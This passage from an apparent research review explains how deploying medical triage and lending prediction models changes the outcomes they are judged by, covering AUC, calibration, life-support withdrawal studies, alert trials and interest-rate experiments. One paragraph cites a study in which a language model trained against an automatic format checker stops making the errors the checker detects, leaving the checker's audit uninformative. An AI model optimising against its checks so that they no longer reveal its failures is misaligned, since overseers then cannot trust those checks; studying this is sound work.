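None of these conditions involves the model's accuracy on historical data. A high AUC in a validation study, even one at another hospital, therefore doesn't guarantee that acting on the model will help patients.

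### What a change in AUC means

To interpret a change in AUC, an evaluator needs to know whether the predicted outcome is desirable and whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one. van Amsterdam and colleagues list eight cases, which fit into four rows:

| Predicted outcome and policy | Treated before | Who is affected | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable; treat patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Patients with a poor prognosis lose treatment | Harm | Benefit |
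| Desirable; treat patients with a good prognosis | No one | Patients with a good prognosis gain treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable; treat patients at high risk | Everyone | Patients at low risk lose treatment | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable; treat patients at high risk | No one | Patients at high risk gain treatment | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy model belongs in the first row. In the third row, which is the least intuitive, a higher AUC means that low-risk patients do even better without the treatment, so the treatment must have been hurting them.

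The triage agent that prompts extra care belongs in the last row, because it predicts death and nobody received extra care before deployment. Its AUC falls from 0.819 to 0.737, which correctly indicates a benefit. The rival agent belongs in the same row. It prevents 40 deaths instead of 30, and its AUC falls from 0.75 to 0.54, barely better than chance.

The mirror agent, whose flags lead staff to withdraw care, belongs in the first row even though it also predicts death. Everyone received usual care before deployment, and now only patients with a good prognosis do, so the outcome to look up is survival. Counting survivors instead of deaths doesn't change the AUC, as long as the ranking is reversed too. The AUC rises from 0.819 to 0.895, which correctly indicates harm. An analyst who noted only that the agent predicts death, that everyone had received care and that the AUC rose would choose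 the third row and conclude that the agent was beneficial, despite 60 extra deaths.

The right row therefore depends on how the hospital uses a model, which can change after the purchase. Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery at the University of Edinburgh, gave an example in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study suggesting potential patient harms*. A hospital introduces a tool that predicts recovery after knee replacement, to find patients who would benefit from intensive rehabilitation. Rehabilitation proves too expensive to offer widely, so the hospital reserves it for patients with the best predicted recovery. The others get fewer physiotherapy sessions and recover more slowly, so the tool looks accurate.

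### Calibration before and after deployment

Calibration is not necessarily a safer check than the AUC. A model may be calibrated on the historical records and then lead doctors to treat one group but not the other. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that such a model stays calibrated after deployment only if, in each group, either treatment did not change or treatment has no effect on the outcome rate.

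If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, each group's forecast equals its outcome rate under both the old and new policies, so the two rates must be equal. The difference between them is the change in treatment multiplied by the effect of treatment, so either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment had no effect on its outcome rate. The triage agent forecasts a 30% death rate for flagged patients, and this can remain correct after they receive extra care only if the care does not change their death rate.

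The theorem requires a forecast to be calibrated both before and after deployment. The hospital forecast that settled at 50% was calibrated after deployment, but it would have been miscalibrated on the records from before there were any forecasts, when 20% of patients died.

van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. This is too strong, because the theorem covers only the outcome that the model predicts. Suppose the cancer centre had used its model the other way round and stopped treating the slow-growing tumours. Six-month survival would have stayed at 60% and 40%, and the model would have remained calibrated with the same AUC. But 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for their survival, which was the purpose of the exercise.

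### How large the distortion can be

van Amsterdam and colleagues also checked whether harmful, self-fulfilling models arise only with unusually powerful treatments. They calculated the AUC and the outcomes before and after deployment for more than 4,600 combinations of assumptions. An untreated patient in the reference group had a 38% chance of the outcome, and treatment multiplied the odds by somewhere between 1/2.5 and 2.5. At the extremes, it lowered the chance to 20% or raised it to 60%. The effect could also differ between the two groups by a factor in the same range.

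Harmful models with a higher AUC appeared at many sizes of treatment effect, including when the effect was similar in both groups. In some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. These models also appeared when treatment helped one group and hurt the other, where the theory does not predict whether the AUC will rise or fall. They still appeared when the researchers excluded treatments that do harm on average, which doctors are unlikely to be using. The calculations therefore show that ordinary treatments can produce the problem, but they cannot show how often, because the researchers used no patient data and did not know how common each combination is.

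Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the opposite error, in which a helpful model looks broken. They started with the real records and scores of a published hospital model. If the model flagged a patient who had received no intervention, they changed the record, with some probability, to show one. If that patient had suffered the adverse outcome, they then erased the outcome with a second probability, representing the intervention's effectiveness. They left the scores unchanged.

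As both probabilities approached 1, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, fell from 0.36 to 0.00. An AUC below 0.5 means the model appears to rank patients in the wrong order. This happens because patients saved by treatment still have high scores but now count as healthy, while most of the remaining adverse outcomes are among patients with low scores. No hospital will treat every flagged patient successfully, so these figures are the limit of the distortion for this model.

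Ansari and colleagues estimated the bias at more moderate levels in a separate simulation of a million patients and 100 clinicians who differed in how often they used the model's alerts. When the alerts raised the share of patients receiving the intervention by 16 percentage points, observed sensitivity was about 40% below its true value and observed precision about 65% below. A model with a true sensitivity of 80% would appear to have 48%, and a true precision of 30% would appear to be roughly 10%.

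These errors are larger than those in the triage example, where 20 more patients in every 100 receive extra care, yet recall falls by only 17% and precision by 50% in relative terms. One reason is that extra care halves the risk of death, while the simulated intervention divides an average patient's odds of the adverse outcome by about 22,000. Few real treatments have nearly so large an effect, so the bias in practice should usually be smaller for the same increase in treatment.

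Ansari and colleagues show that the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome, stays correct after deployment if the model changes care only through its alerts. For the triage agent, it is 98% under usual care, after extra care, and after staff withdraw care from the flagged patients, so it can't be used to detect harm.

In one simulated scenario, another prompt for the same intervention, such as a new laboratory test, was introduced at the same time as the model, and observed precision was too low even when the model's own alerts led to no extra treatment. Ansari and colleagues derive formulas that correct for these biases, which a later section covers. Their simulated interventions never hurt anyone, so their finding that more successful models look worse does not apply to cases like the radiotherapy example.

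### When the assumptions fail

Most risk scores have many levels, and with more than two groups the AUC can move in the wrong direction. Suppose 300 patients fall into three equal groups with death risks of 5%, 30% and 40%. A hospital starts giving everyone with a risk above 20% a treatment that nobody received before. Deaths fall from 30 to 5 in the middle group, but 40 of the sickest patients still die. Although the treatment saves 25 lives, the AUC rises from 0.71 to 0.78 because the sickest group now differs more from the other two. According to the last row of the table, this rise would indicate harm.

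An evaluator can avoid this mistake by calculating the AUC of the flag, which records only whether a patient was above the threshold. The theory applies to the flag because it is a yes-or-no feature, and its AUC falls from 0.68 to 0.64, as it should for a beneficial policy.

The requirement that doctors previously treated everyone or no one is harder to relax. Doctors usually treat some patients and not others, and a new model may then take treatment from one group and give it to another. Two hypothetical hospitals each have 100 high-risk and 100 low-risk patients. Both used to treat half of each group and now treat all the high-risk patients and none of the low-risk ones. At the first hospital, the treatment mainly helps people at low risk. Deaths fall from 39 to 38 in the high-risk group and rise from 15 to 20 in the low-risk group. At the second, it mainly helps people at high risk, and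 deaths fall from 30 to 20 in that group and rise from 19 to 20 in the other. The AUC falls from 0.65 to 0.61 at the first hospital and from 0.57 to 0.50 at the second, but the first has four more deaths and the second has nine fewer. Harm to one group also no longer always means harm on average, as it did in the original setting, where nothing changed for the other group.

The results also depend on the mix of patients staying the same. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) distinguishes prognosis, which predicts an outcome from its causes, from diagnosis, which infers a disease from its symptoms. If the mix of patients changes but patients with the same features still have the same risk, a well-calibrated prognostic model stays calibrated, but its AUC generally changes. For a diagnostic model, a change in how common the disease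 is alters the calibration but not the AUC.

In the triage example, suppose nobody acts on the flags, but the hospital starts admitting sicker patients, so the agent flags 56% of them instead of 20%. The death rates are still 30% among flagged patients and 2% among the others. The AUC falls to 0.737, the same value as when extra care saved 30 lives. A calibration check could distinguish the two situations, because the death rate among flagged patients is 30% here but was 15% when they received extra care.

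van Amsterdam tested part of this theory on 1,170 published validations of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. The variance of the relative change in AUC, from the original study to later validations, was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. That fits the theory, but only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no measures of calibration. At the least, evaluators should expect a prognostic model's AUC to vary for reasons unrelated to its effect on patients.

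Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, found a related problem in the training of AI models, where developers use automatic checkers to score one requirement of a task. In one experiment, a language model solved school mathematics problems, and an answer had to be in the right format as well as meet the rest of the target. The share of failed answers that were in the right format rose from about 16% before training to 96% afterwards. Over the same period, the AUC of a perfect format checker for separating successful answers from failed ones fell from 0.922 to 0.519. The checker was as accurate as before, but the language model had almost stopped making the mistakes that the checker could detect. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing such a checker directly on format failures, and keeping examples of them for that purpose.

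### Why the table is for past deployments

van Amsterdam and colleagues do not recommend their table for evaluating new models. They offer it as a way to find out whether a model did harm when a hospital deployed it without a proper evaluation. An AUC from after deployment exists only once patients have lived or died under the new policy, so the table can reveal harm but cannot prevent it. For new models, they recommend methods that predict outcomes under each treatment, and trials in which chance decides which caregivers have access to the model.

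Even for a past deployment, comparing death rates before and after often gives better evidence than the AUC. An evaluator can make this comparison if the mix of patients and everything else stayed the same, which the table already requires. It is also more precise. With 1,000 patients in each period, the triage agent's AUC falls by 0.082, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.084, so the fall could be due to chance. Deaths fall by 30, with a margin of about 21. Van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that such before-and-after comparisons go wrong if other policies change at the same time or outcomes were already improving, but those changes can also distort a comparison of AUCs. The table is therefore most useful when only the AUCs have been published.

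Regulators have paid more attention to accuracy. Van Amsterdam and colleagues reviewed guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency, and found that the post-deployment monitoring it describes mostly covers predictive performance. In the Science Media Centre piece, Ian Simpson, a professor of biomedical informatics at the University of Edinburgh, made the same point about regulators in general. He added that Britain's National Health Service did not yet use outcome-prediction models widely, and that the problem was less serious with the diagnostic tools it did use, because doctors normally follow existing treatment procedures after a diagnosis.

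## How much do medical decisions change the prognoses they are judged by?

The largest effects in medicine probably come from decisions to withdraw life support after a cardiac arrest. Patients who survive the arrest usually reach intensive care in a coma, because their brains have gone without oxygen, and doctors have to predict whether they will wake up. If the outlook seems poor, the doctors and the family often agree to withdraw life support, such as a ventilator, and the patient almost always dies. These decisions therefore show how large a performative effect can get. Doctors, not AI agents, made the decisions in the cardiac-arrest studies below, but developers train and test prognostic models on the resulting records.

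As with the mirror agent, a wrongly pessimistic prognosis stays hidden once treatment ends. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) point out in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* that doctors can discover a wrongly optimistic prognosis, because they continue treatment and see the bad outcome. Continuing to treat patients with a poor prognosis would test the pessimistic predictions too, but it could leave some of them in the condition that they and their families wanted to avoid.

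An established test's errors can make a new test look more accurate than it is. Even if researchers hide a brain-wave algorithm's predictions from doctors, the doctors may still withdraw treatment because of an established test, such as one that checks whether the brain responds to electrical pulses on a nerve. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for that test. A false positive can lead to a death, and if the algorithm made the same mistake, that death counts as a correct prediction. Mertens and colleagues also cite a review in which only 9 of 73 studies reported hiding the predictions from doctors.

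### Places where doctors rarely withdraw treatment

To estimate how many of these patients would have recovered, researchers need similar patients whose treatment continued. Lagebrant, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy on long-term neurological outcome*, found them in South Korean and Italian cohorts with little or no withdrawal. The withdrawal group was 497 patients from two international trials of temperature control after cardiac arrest. Doctors had withdrawn their treatment for neurological reasons more than 72 hours after the arrest, and European guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis.

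The guidelines list signs of a poor outcome, such as severe damage on a brain scan. They classify a poor outcome as likely if a patient has two or more signs. If the patient has one or none, the prognosis is indeterminate, and the guidelines suggest waiting and examining the patient again. Lagebrant and colleagues paired patients in the withdrawal group with Korean patients and, in a separate analysis, with Italian patients. Both members of a pair had the same number of signs and a similar estimated chance of withdrawal, given their age, the length of the arrest and other features. Patients had a good recovery if they could manage basic daily activities without help six months later.

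Among patients with two or more signs, no one recovered well in either group. There were 133 pairs with Korean controls and 69 with Italian ones. Everyone in the withdrawal group died, while 15% of the Korean controls and 25% of the Italian ones survived with severe disability. Whether the decision changed the outcome therefore depends on which outcome an evaluator chooses. An agent that predicts death would look more accurate on these records than it really is, but an agent that predicts a poor recovery, with death and severe disability counted together, would not. (Even so, a few good recoveries may be possible. There were none among all 413 controls with two or more signs, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%.)

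Among all matched patients, whatever their number of signs, one of 298 (0.3%) in the Korean comparison recovered well after withdrawal, compared with 55 of 298 controls (18%). In the Italian comparison, none of 166 did, compared with 43 of 166 controls (26%). The paper's abstract gives these percentages for patients with an indeterminate prognosis, but its tables show that they cover all matched patients, about half of whom had two or more signs. No control with two or more signs recovered well, so the controls' good recoveries must all have been among the other 148 Korean and 94 Italian controls. The rate for controls with an indeterminate prognosis was therefore about 37% in the Korean comparison and 46% in the Italian one, roughly twice the rates in the abstract.

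If an AI agent tested on these records predicted a poor recovery for exactly the 497 patients whose treatment doctors withdrew, its precision would be 99.8%, because only one of them recovered well. But Lagebrant and colleagues also reweighted the controls to resemble the whole withdrawal group, and estimated that 17% to 18% of the group would have recovered well with continued treatment. If so, the agent's precision would have been about 82% had treatment continued, and the test counts more than 80 wrong predictions as correct. A better agent that identified the patients who would have recovered well as likely to recover would get a worse score, because nearly all of them died.

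The 18% may well be too high. Doctors at the bedside notice things that the researchers could not match on, and they presumably withdrew treatment from the patients who looked worst. Comparing whole cohorts avoids this problem because it also includes the patients whose treatment continued. If withdrawal had prevented a good recovery in 88 of the 2,768 eligible trial patients, as the estimate implies, the trial patients should have done about three percentage points worse than similar patients in Korea and Italy. But when Lagebrant and colleagues matched eligible patients from the trials with those from the other two cohorts, 31% to 32% recovered well in both groups. This does not refute the estimate, because better care in the trials, or chance, could have hidden a gap of that size.

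There may also be an error in the other direction. Patients in the withdrawal group had typically received four of the guideline tests, while the Korean controls had received only two, so some controls probably had signs that nobody looked for.

Later withdrawals of treatment appeared to prevent more recoveries than earlier ones. Of the controls matched to patients whose treatment ended before the median time of 143 hours, 10% to 15% recovered well, compared with 23% to 30% of those matched to patients whose treatment ended later. Doctors probably withdrew treatment first in the clearest cases, since 71% of the earlier group had two or more signs, compared with 54% of the later group.

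### What experts expected

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) instead asked experts what would have happened with continued treatment. Of the 2,391 comatose patients they studied at one American centre, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, while 340 left hospital still unresponsive or became brain-dead. Whether the other 1,431 could have recovered was uncertain. Doctors had withdrawn treatment from 867 of them because of a poor neurological prognosis, and 564 had died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues counted the 564 as uncertain because doctors might have withheld some treatments from them too. Without further assumptions, the share of all patients who could have recovered is anywhere from 26% to 86%.

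A panel of 38 experts reviewed the uncertain cases in groups of three or four. Each expert independently estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued. In 63.8% of cases, at least one expert put the chance at 1% or more. Stricter thresholds give much smaller shares:

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert | All experts |
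|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% | 15.9% |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

The 63.8% is easy to misread as the share of patients who would have recovered. It represents 913 patients, and if each of them had exactly a 1% chance, about nine would have recovered. The figure also depends on the size of the groups, because a larger group is more likely to include one optimist. (Lagebrant and colleagues cite the panel as agreeing on a chance above 1% in a third of cases, but Elmer and colleagues report 15.9%.)

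The experts knew that the patients had died, and how, which may have made them more pessimistic. They had also spent their careers in a field where withdrawing treatment hides mistaken prognoses. As a check, Elmer and colleagues mixed in 30 patients who had recovered and concealed their outcomes. The experts did well on these, with no estimate below the 25% to 50% category. This shows that they can recognise patients who recover under current practice, but not that they are right about patients whose treatment ended. Timing is another reason for doubt, because a quarter of the neurological withdrawals came within 37 hours of the arrest, while half of the patients who recovered took more than 47 hours to wake up.

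The experts' estimates imply that perhaps a few percent of these patients would have recovered, far fewer than the 18% from the matched comparison. Part of the gap may arise because the panel's cases include organ failure and very early deaths. But the panel also counted patients who were conscious but dependent on others as recovered, and this looser definition should have raised its estimate. The matched comparison probably overstates lost recoveries, and the experts may understate them. The performative effect on patients with an indeterminate prognosis is probably substantial, but its size is uncertain by a factor of several.

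### Ten models and one patient

Developers of a prognostic model have to decide how to handle data from patients whose treatment ended early. In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) use the term "label indeterminacy" for cases where some outcomes are unknowable and developers have no principled way to choose a method for filling them in. They studied 2,676 comatose patients from an American hospital. The true outcome was known for 1,026, and doctors had withdrawn treatment from the other 1,650.

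Schoeffer and colleagues trained ten models with the same type of algorithm and the same clinical information, varying only how each model handled the 1,650 patients. One left them out. Another recorded them all as non-recoveries, which is common practice in medical research. A third gave each the outcome of the most similar patient whose outcome was known. Several used the expert panel's ratings.

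On patients with known outcomes, the models performed almost equally well, with AUCs between 0.921 and 0.927. For the other patients, their predictions differed widely on who had a 1% or lower chance of recovery, a threshold that doctors often use when deciding about withdrawal.

| Treatment of the 1,650 patients in training | Share of them predicted to have a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|
| Recorded as non-recoveries | 52.0% |
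| Left out | 30.1% |
| Given the outcome of the most similar patient | 23.4% |
| Given every expert's estimate | 6.7% |
| Given the most optimistic expert's estimate | 0.6% |

The last two figures are partly due to a coding choice. Schoeffer and colleagues used the top of each range on the experts' scale, so a rating of "5% to 10%" became 10%, which made the models more optimistic.

The models also ranked patients differently, so optimism doesn't explain all the disagreement. For one patient, the model trained on the most optimistic ratings predicted a chance of recovery above 70%, while the model based on similar patients predicted less than 5%. For another patient, the same two models reversed positions. For 323 patients (19.6%), one model predicted a chance of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%.

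An evaluator who sees only the AUC on known outcomes would have no reason to prefer any of the ten models, even though the choice could determine whether a patient lives. Schoeffer and colleagues recommend that evaluators report accuracy for patients with known outcomes and, separately, how far the models' predictions diverge for the rest. They also suggest that developers predict something observable instead, such as how experts judged similar patients. The model would then not depend on the missing outcomes, but it would reproduce any excessive pessimism in the experts' judgments.

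These findings apply to a triage agent trained on hospital records. If withdrawals count as non-recoveries, the agent learns which patients doctors stopped treating, and it scores better on tests using similar records when it agrees with those decisions. How much further harm it does depends on whether doctors treat its prediction as one opinion among several or as a reason to stop treatment earlier. If hospitals everywhere adopted the same agent and followed it, researchers would also lose the differences in practice that made the comparison with Korea and Italy possible.

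### Alerts that prevent deaths

When early-warning systems work, their predictions are self-defeating, because staff act on the alerts and prevent the predicted outcomes. The best way to measure this effect is to compare live alerts, which staff see, with silent alerts, which the system records but does not show them.

*Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) came close to this design. Kaiser Permanente, an American health-care provider, introduced an alert system at 19 of its Californian hospitals, one after another. The system calculated each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and issued an alert when that risk reached 8%. Specially trained nurses reviewed the alerts remotely and called the hospital's rapid-response team. The researchers worked out afterwards which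 patients would have triggered an alert at hospitals where the system was not yet active.

Of the patients who reached the threshold, 15.8% died within 30 days at hospitals with the live system, compared with 20.4% at hospitals without it. After adjustment for differences between patients and trends over time, live alerts were associated with a 16% lower risk of death (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Patients who never reached the threshold did no worse, so there was no sign that the alerts had drawn care away from them.

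The order in which the hospitals adopted the system was mostly not random, and Escobar found no consistent changes in treatment that could explain the lower death rate. A general improvement in the hospitals' culture may therefore account for some of the decline. A more recent before-and-after study has a weaker design because it cannot easily separate the effect of alerts from the effect of other changes over the same period. At 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals, the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after staff began to receive alerts from the Epic Deterioration Index, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*.

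*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of a sepsis alert on 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. The alert first ran silently on all the wards, then went live on another group of them every few months, in random order. Among 60,055 patients, the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with live alerts (95% confidence interval 7% to 23%). Staff also responded to the live alerts, ordering intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert for 14.4% of patients on live wards, compared with 6.8% on silent ones, according to Critical Care Reviews.

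The unadjusted death rates, however, were almost the same, at 3.2% with live alerts and 3.1% with silent ones. The trial took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the live periods came later. Of the patients admitted under live alerts, 11.8% had COVID-19 on admission, compared with 5.2% of the others. This difference is a good reason to adjust the death rates, but the estimated benefit then depends heavily on the statistical model. Sensible Medicine criticised the journal article for not mentioning the unadjusted difference in deaths. Live alerts also had apparent downsides, including 20% higher adjusted odds of starting dialysis. Some staff on silent wards saw alerts anyway, probably because patients moved between wards, which would have reduced the measured effect.

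In both studies, the adjusted reduction in deaths was about a sixth, much less than the 50% assumed for the triage agent's flagged patients in the running example. If extra care reduced their deaths by 16%, 50 of the 200 flagged patients would die, compared with 60 without extra care. Precision would fall from 30% to 25% and recall from 79% to 76%. An evaluator could easily mistake this change for ordinary drift, and a hospital would be unlikely to switch the agent off because of it.

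A larger effect appeared in the randomised trial described in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, in which an AI system read heart tracings and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of death. Among patients with high-risk tracings, 0.2% died of cardiac causes when doctors received the alert and 2.4% when they did not. If an evaluator scored the alerts against cardiac deaths, their precision would be about a twelfth of what it would be if doctors had not received them. The confidence interval is very wide, from a 44% to a 99% reduction in risk.

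At the other extreme, *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a randomised trial in which a computer paged clinicians when patients with suspected sepsis were at risk of missing recommended treatment. The pages raised the share of patients who received that treatment from 17.1% to 22.7%, but the death rate was almost the same with the pages (8.4%) as without them (8.3%). With 1,377 patients, the margin of error on the difference in death rates was about three percentage points, so the trial could not rule out a moderate effect. A large effect was unlikely from the start because the pages led to treatment for only about six more patients in every hundred. Even if treatment had halved those patients' risk of death, the overall death rate would have fallen by about 0.2 percentage points.

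### Where the effect is large and where it is negligible

The same calculation helps explain the other cases. The performative effect on an outcome rate is roughly the share of patients whose care changes, multiplied by the average effect of that change on the scored outcome.

| Decision or alert | Outcome | Rate without it | Rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal, indeterminate prognosis | No good recovery | 54–63% | 99–100% |
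| Withdrawal, two or more signs | No good recovery | 100% | 100% |
| Withdrawal, two or more signs | Death | 75–85% | 100% |
| High-risk heart tracing | Cardiac death | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Kaiser deterioration alert | Death within 30 days | 20.4% | 15.8% |
| Sepsis pages | Death | 8.3% | 8.4% |

Withdrawing life-sustaining treatment always changes a patient's care, so its effect on the outcome depends on what would have happened if treatment had continued. If the patient had a real chance of a good recovery, the effect is large. If there was almost no chance, withdrawal barely changes whether the patient recovers well, and the records are a fair test of the prediction. An alert changes the outcome only if staff would otherwise have missed the danger, they act on the alert in time, and the treatment works.

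Hospitals could estimate part of this effect by measuring how consistently clinicians follow a model's recommendations, as Balcarcel and colleagues suggest. If clinicians nearly always follow them, an apparent loss of accuracy may mean that following the recommendations is preventing the outcomes the model predicts. If clinicians ignore them, the loss must have another cause. But treatment records can miss changes in care that affect outcomes. In the Kaiser study, deaths fell without any consistent change in the recorded care.

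## How much do credit terms change who defaults?

Lenders influence repayment through the terms they set. A higher interest rate raises the borrower's payments, and a higher credit limit allows more debt. A lower limit can leave someone without the cash they needed to get through a bad month. A refusal leaves no repayment record, and Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) note in *Actions Have Consequences* that an applicant may become insolvent because they were denied a loan that would have prevented it.

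Interest rates tend to make credit scores self-fulfilling. Borrowers with a high predicted risk pay more and so default more often, while those with a low predicted risk get cheaper loans, which are easier to repay. Credit limits tend to do the opposite. A borrower whom the agent rates as safe gets a higher limit, runs up more debt and may default because of it, while a low limit may keep a supposedly risky borrower from defaulting. There can be exceptions to both patterns. A high rate may lead people to borrow so much less that they owe less overall, and a low limit may cause the missed payment that the agent predicted.

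### A wrong score that the price makes right

Suppose two groups of borrowers are identical, and 10% of each would default on standard terms. A lending agent wrongly predicts that 14% of the second group will default. The lender has no costs except defaults, loses the whole loan when a borrower defaults, and charges just enough interest to break even. It therefore charges the first group 11.1% and the second 16.3%. If the higher interest raises the second group's default rate by four percentage points, 14% of that group will default, as the agent predicted.

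The higher price causes four more defaults per hundred borrowers in the second group and earns the lender nothing, because the extra interest only covers the losses from those defaults. The agent still passes the usual checks. Its scores are calibrated in both groups, and its AUC is 0.55, although it would have been 0.50 on standard terms, where nothing distinguishes the groups. The price also looks right, because for every 100 loans of $1,000 in the second group, 86 borrowers pay back $1,163 each, which covers the $100,000 lent.

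Refitting the agent to these records would leave the error in place, because each extra point on the score adds exactly one point to the default rate. Refitting would correct the error if the effect were weaker. For example, if the more expensive loan added only one point, the recorded default rate would be 11%, the lender would lower the price, and the score would approach 10% after a few more rounds. If it added eight points, the recorded rate would be 18%, and each refit would raise the price further.

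A lender often can't tell from its ordinary records which of these cases applies. If the agent sets prices by a fixed rule, similar borrowers all get the same price, so the records don't show how they would have repaid at another. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that such data do not, in general, determine the effect of the prediction on the outcome. They also derive the additional error when a lender fits a default model under one pricing model and then switches to another. If the effect is linear and the loss is squared error, the additional error is the square of the effect's strength times the average squared difference between the two pricing models' predictions, so doubling the effect's strength quadruples the additional error.

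### Experiments on interest rates

A high interest rate may change both how people repay and who accepts the loan, so comparing borrowers at different rates mixes the two effects. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated them in an experiment with a South African lender that typically charged 200% a year. The lender wrote to about 58,000 former clients with good repayment histories, offering each a randomly chosen rate. After approving applications, it unexpectedly gave some borrowers a lower rate than the one in the letter. It also told a randomly chosen 47% of clients that they would keep their low rate on new loans for a year if they stayed in good standing.

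Borrowers who accepted the same offer but ended up with different rates had selected themselves in the same way, so any difference in default between them came from the terms. The effect of selection shows up in the comparison between borrowers who accepted different offers but ended up with the same rate. Across 4,348 loans, the rate on the current loan had little clear effect. The only marginally significant estimate implied that cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point would reduce the number of months in arrears by 3%. People who had accepted higher offers defaulted slightly more, but never significantly more. The results might differ for new applicants, whom the lender knows less well.

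The promise of cheap future loans reduced default by 13% to 21%, depending on the measure, even though current payments stayed the same. An evaluator who recorded only the current interest rate would therefore miss the term with the largest effect on default.

*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) analyses a much larger experiment, which ran in Mexico from 2007 to 2009. A bank randomly assigned 144,000 cardholders to annual interest rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%, and to minimum monthly payments of 5% or 10% of the amount due. They already had the card, so the new terms could not affect who took it. The bank also did not tell the department that set credit limits which terms each cardholder had, and limits did not differ noticeably between the groups.

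After 26 months, 19% of cardholders on the highest rate and the lower minimum payment had defaulted. Cutting the rate by 30 percentage points reduced default by 2.5 percentage points. A ten-point change, closer to what regulators have considered, moved default by only 0.84 points. Cardholders on low rates bought more but owed less overall because interest accumulated more slowly on their old debt. Default fell mainly among people who had already used most of their credit limit.

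The interest rate cut had no detectable effect on defaults among the newest customers, who had held the card for less than a year. Of these customers, 36% defaulted, compared with 18% of those who had held it for more than two years, but the interest rate does not seem to explain their high default rate. Castellanos and colleagues suggest that new customers have fewer alternatives, so they value the card more and try to keep it whatever the rate. A lender has the shortest credit histories for these customers and is probably most likely to misprice their credit, but here the wrong interest rate would not have become correct by changing how many of them defaulted.

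Experts had expected much larger effects. Mexican regulators predicted that the 30-point cut would reduce default by 8.6 points within 18 months, and respondents on a forecasting platform for social scientists predicted 5 points. Default actually fell by about one point. An analysis of cardholders whose employers had shed staff found that losing a job raised default by 7.6 points over the same period. An evaluator who sees defaults rise after a lender adopts a new pricing agent should therefore check the labour market before attributing the rise to the agent.

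### Why estimates of the rate effect disagree

Castellanos and colleagues compare studies by their elasticity, the percentage change in default for each 1% change in the interest rate. Their own estimate is 0.20, and they put Karlan and Zinman's South African result at 0.27. DeFusco and colleagues (2022) found almost no effect, with an elasticity of 0.01. But the elasticity was 1.8 in Karlan and Zinman's later study (2019) and 2.2 in a 2009 study of American subprime car loans by Adams, Einav and Levin.

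In the two-group example, the second group's interest rate is about 47% higher than the first group's, in relative terms. The table shows roughly what each elasticity would imply for a group the agent scored at 14%. Results from loans at 45% or 200% interest may not apply well to loans at 16%, so only the broad pattern matters.

| Study | Elasticity | Implied default rate in the second group |
|---|---|---|
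| DeFusco and colleagues (2022) | 0.01 | 10% |
| Castellanos and colleagues | 0.20 | 11% |
| Karlan and Zinman (2009) | 0.27 | 11% |
| Karlan and Zinman (2019) | 1.8 | 18% |
| Adams, Einav and Levin (2009) | 2.2 | 20% |

The agent would look exactly right at 14%, but none of the studies found that figure. The score looks too pessimistic with the three lower elasticities, and refitting would mostly correct it. With the two higher ones, it looks too optimistic, and refitting would make the price worse. All the experiments found that higher rates mean more defaults, but whether the lender would revise its score up or down depends on which estimate is right.

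Castellanos and colleagues suspect that how long the borrowers had been customers explains part of the disagreement. The size of the debt may matter too. They calculate that losing 1,000 pesos of cash flow over 18 months raised default by 0.36 to 0.51 points, whether the cause was a higher rate, a higher minimum payment or a lost job. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the same rate increase should raise default much more on a large car loan than on a credit card with a small balance.

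An experiment in Türkiye casts doubt on this explanation. A bank randomly offered different kinds of relief to 20,944 borrowers who had fallen behind on unsecured loans (Aydın 2024, *Forbearance vs. Interest Rates*). Suspending repayments of principal cuts the next payments on a typical loan by about 60%, while lowering the annual rate from 16% to 12% cuts them by only about 5%. Yet the rate cut reduced delinquency the most. Aydın concludes that many borrowers also consider how much they will have to pay later. Cutting future payments by a dollar reduced default as much as cutting the immediate payment by 30 cents.

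The results of the two experiments may be compatible. Aydın found that borrowers with few assets or long-standing arrears responded less to future payments and more to immediate ones. The newest Mexican cardholders were also short of cash, and a lower interest rate does little for such people in the first few months. If so, a single figure for the effect of price on default will be wrong for many of a lender's customers, even if it is right on average.

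### Repayment schedules and credit limits

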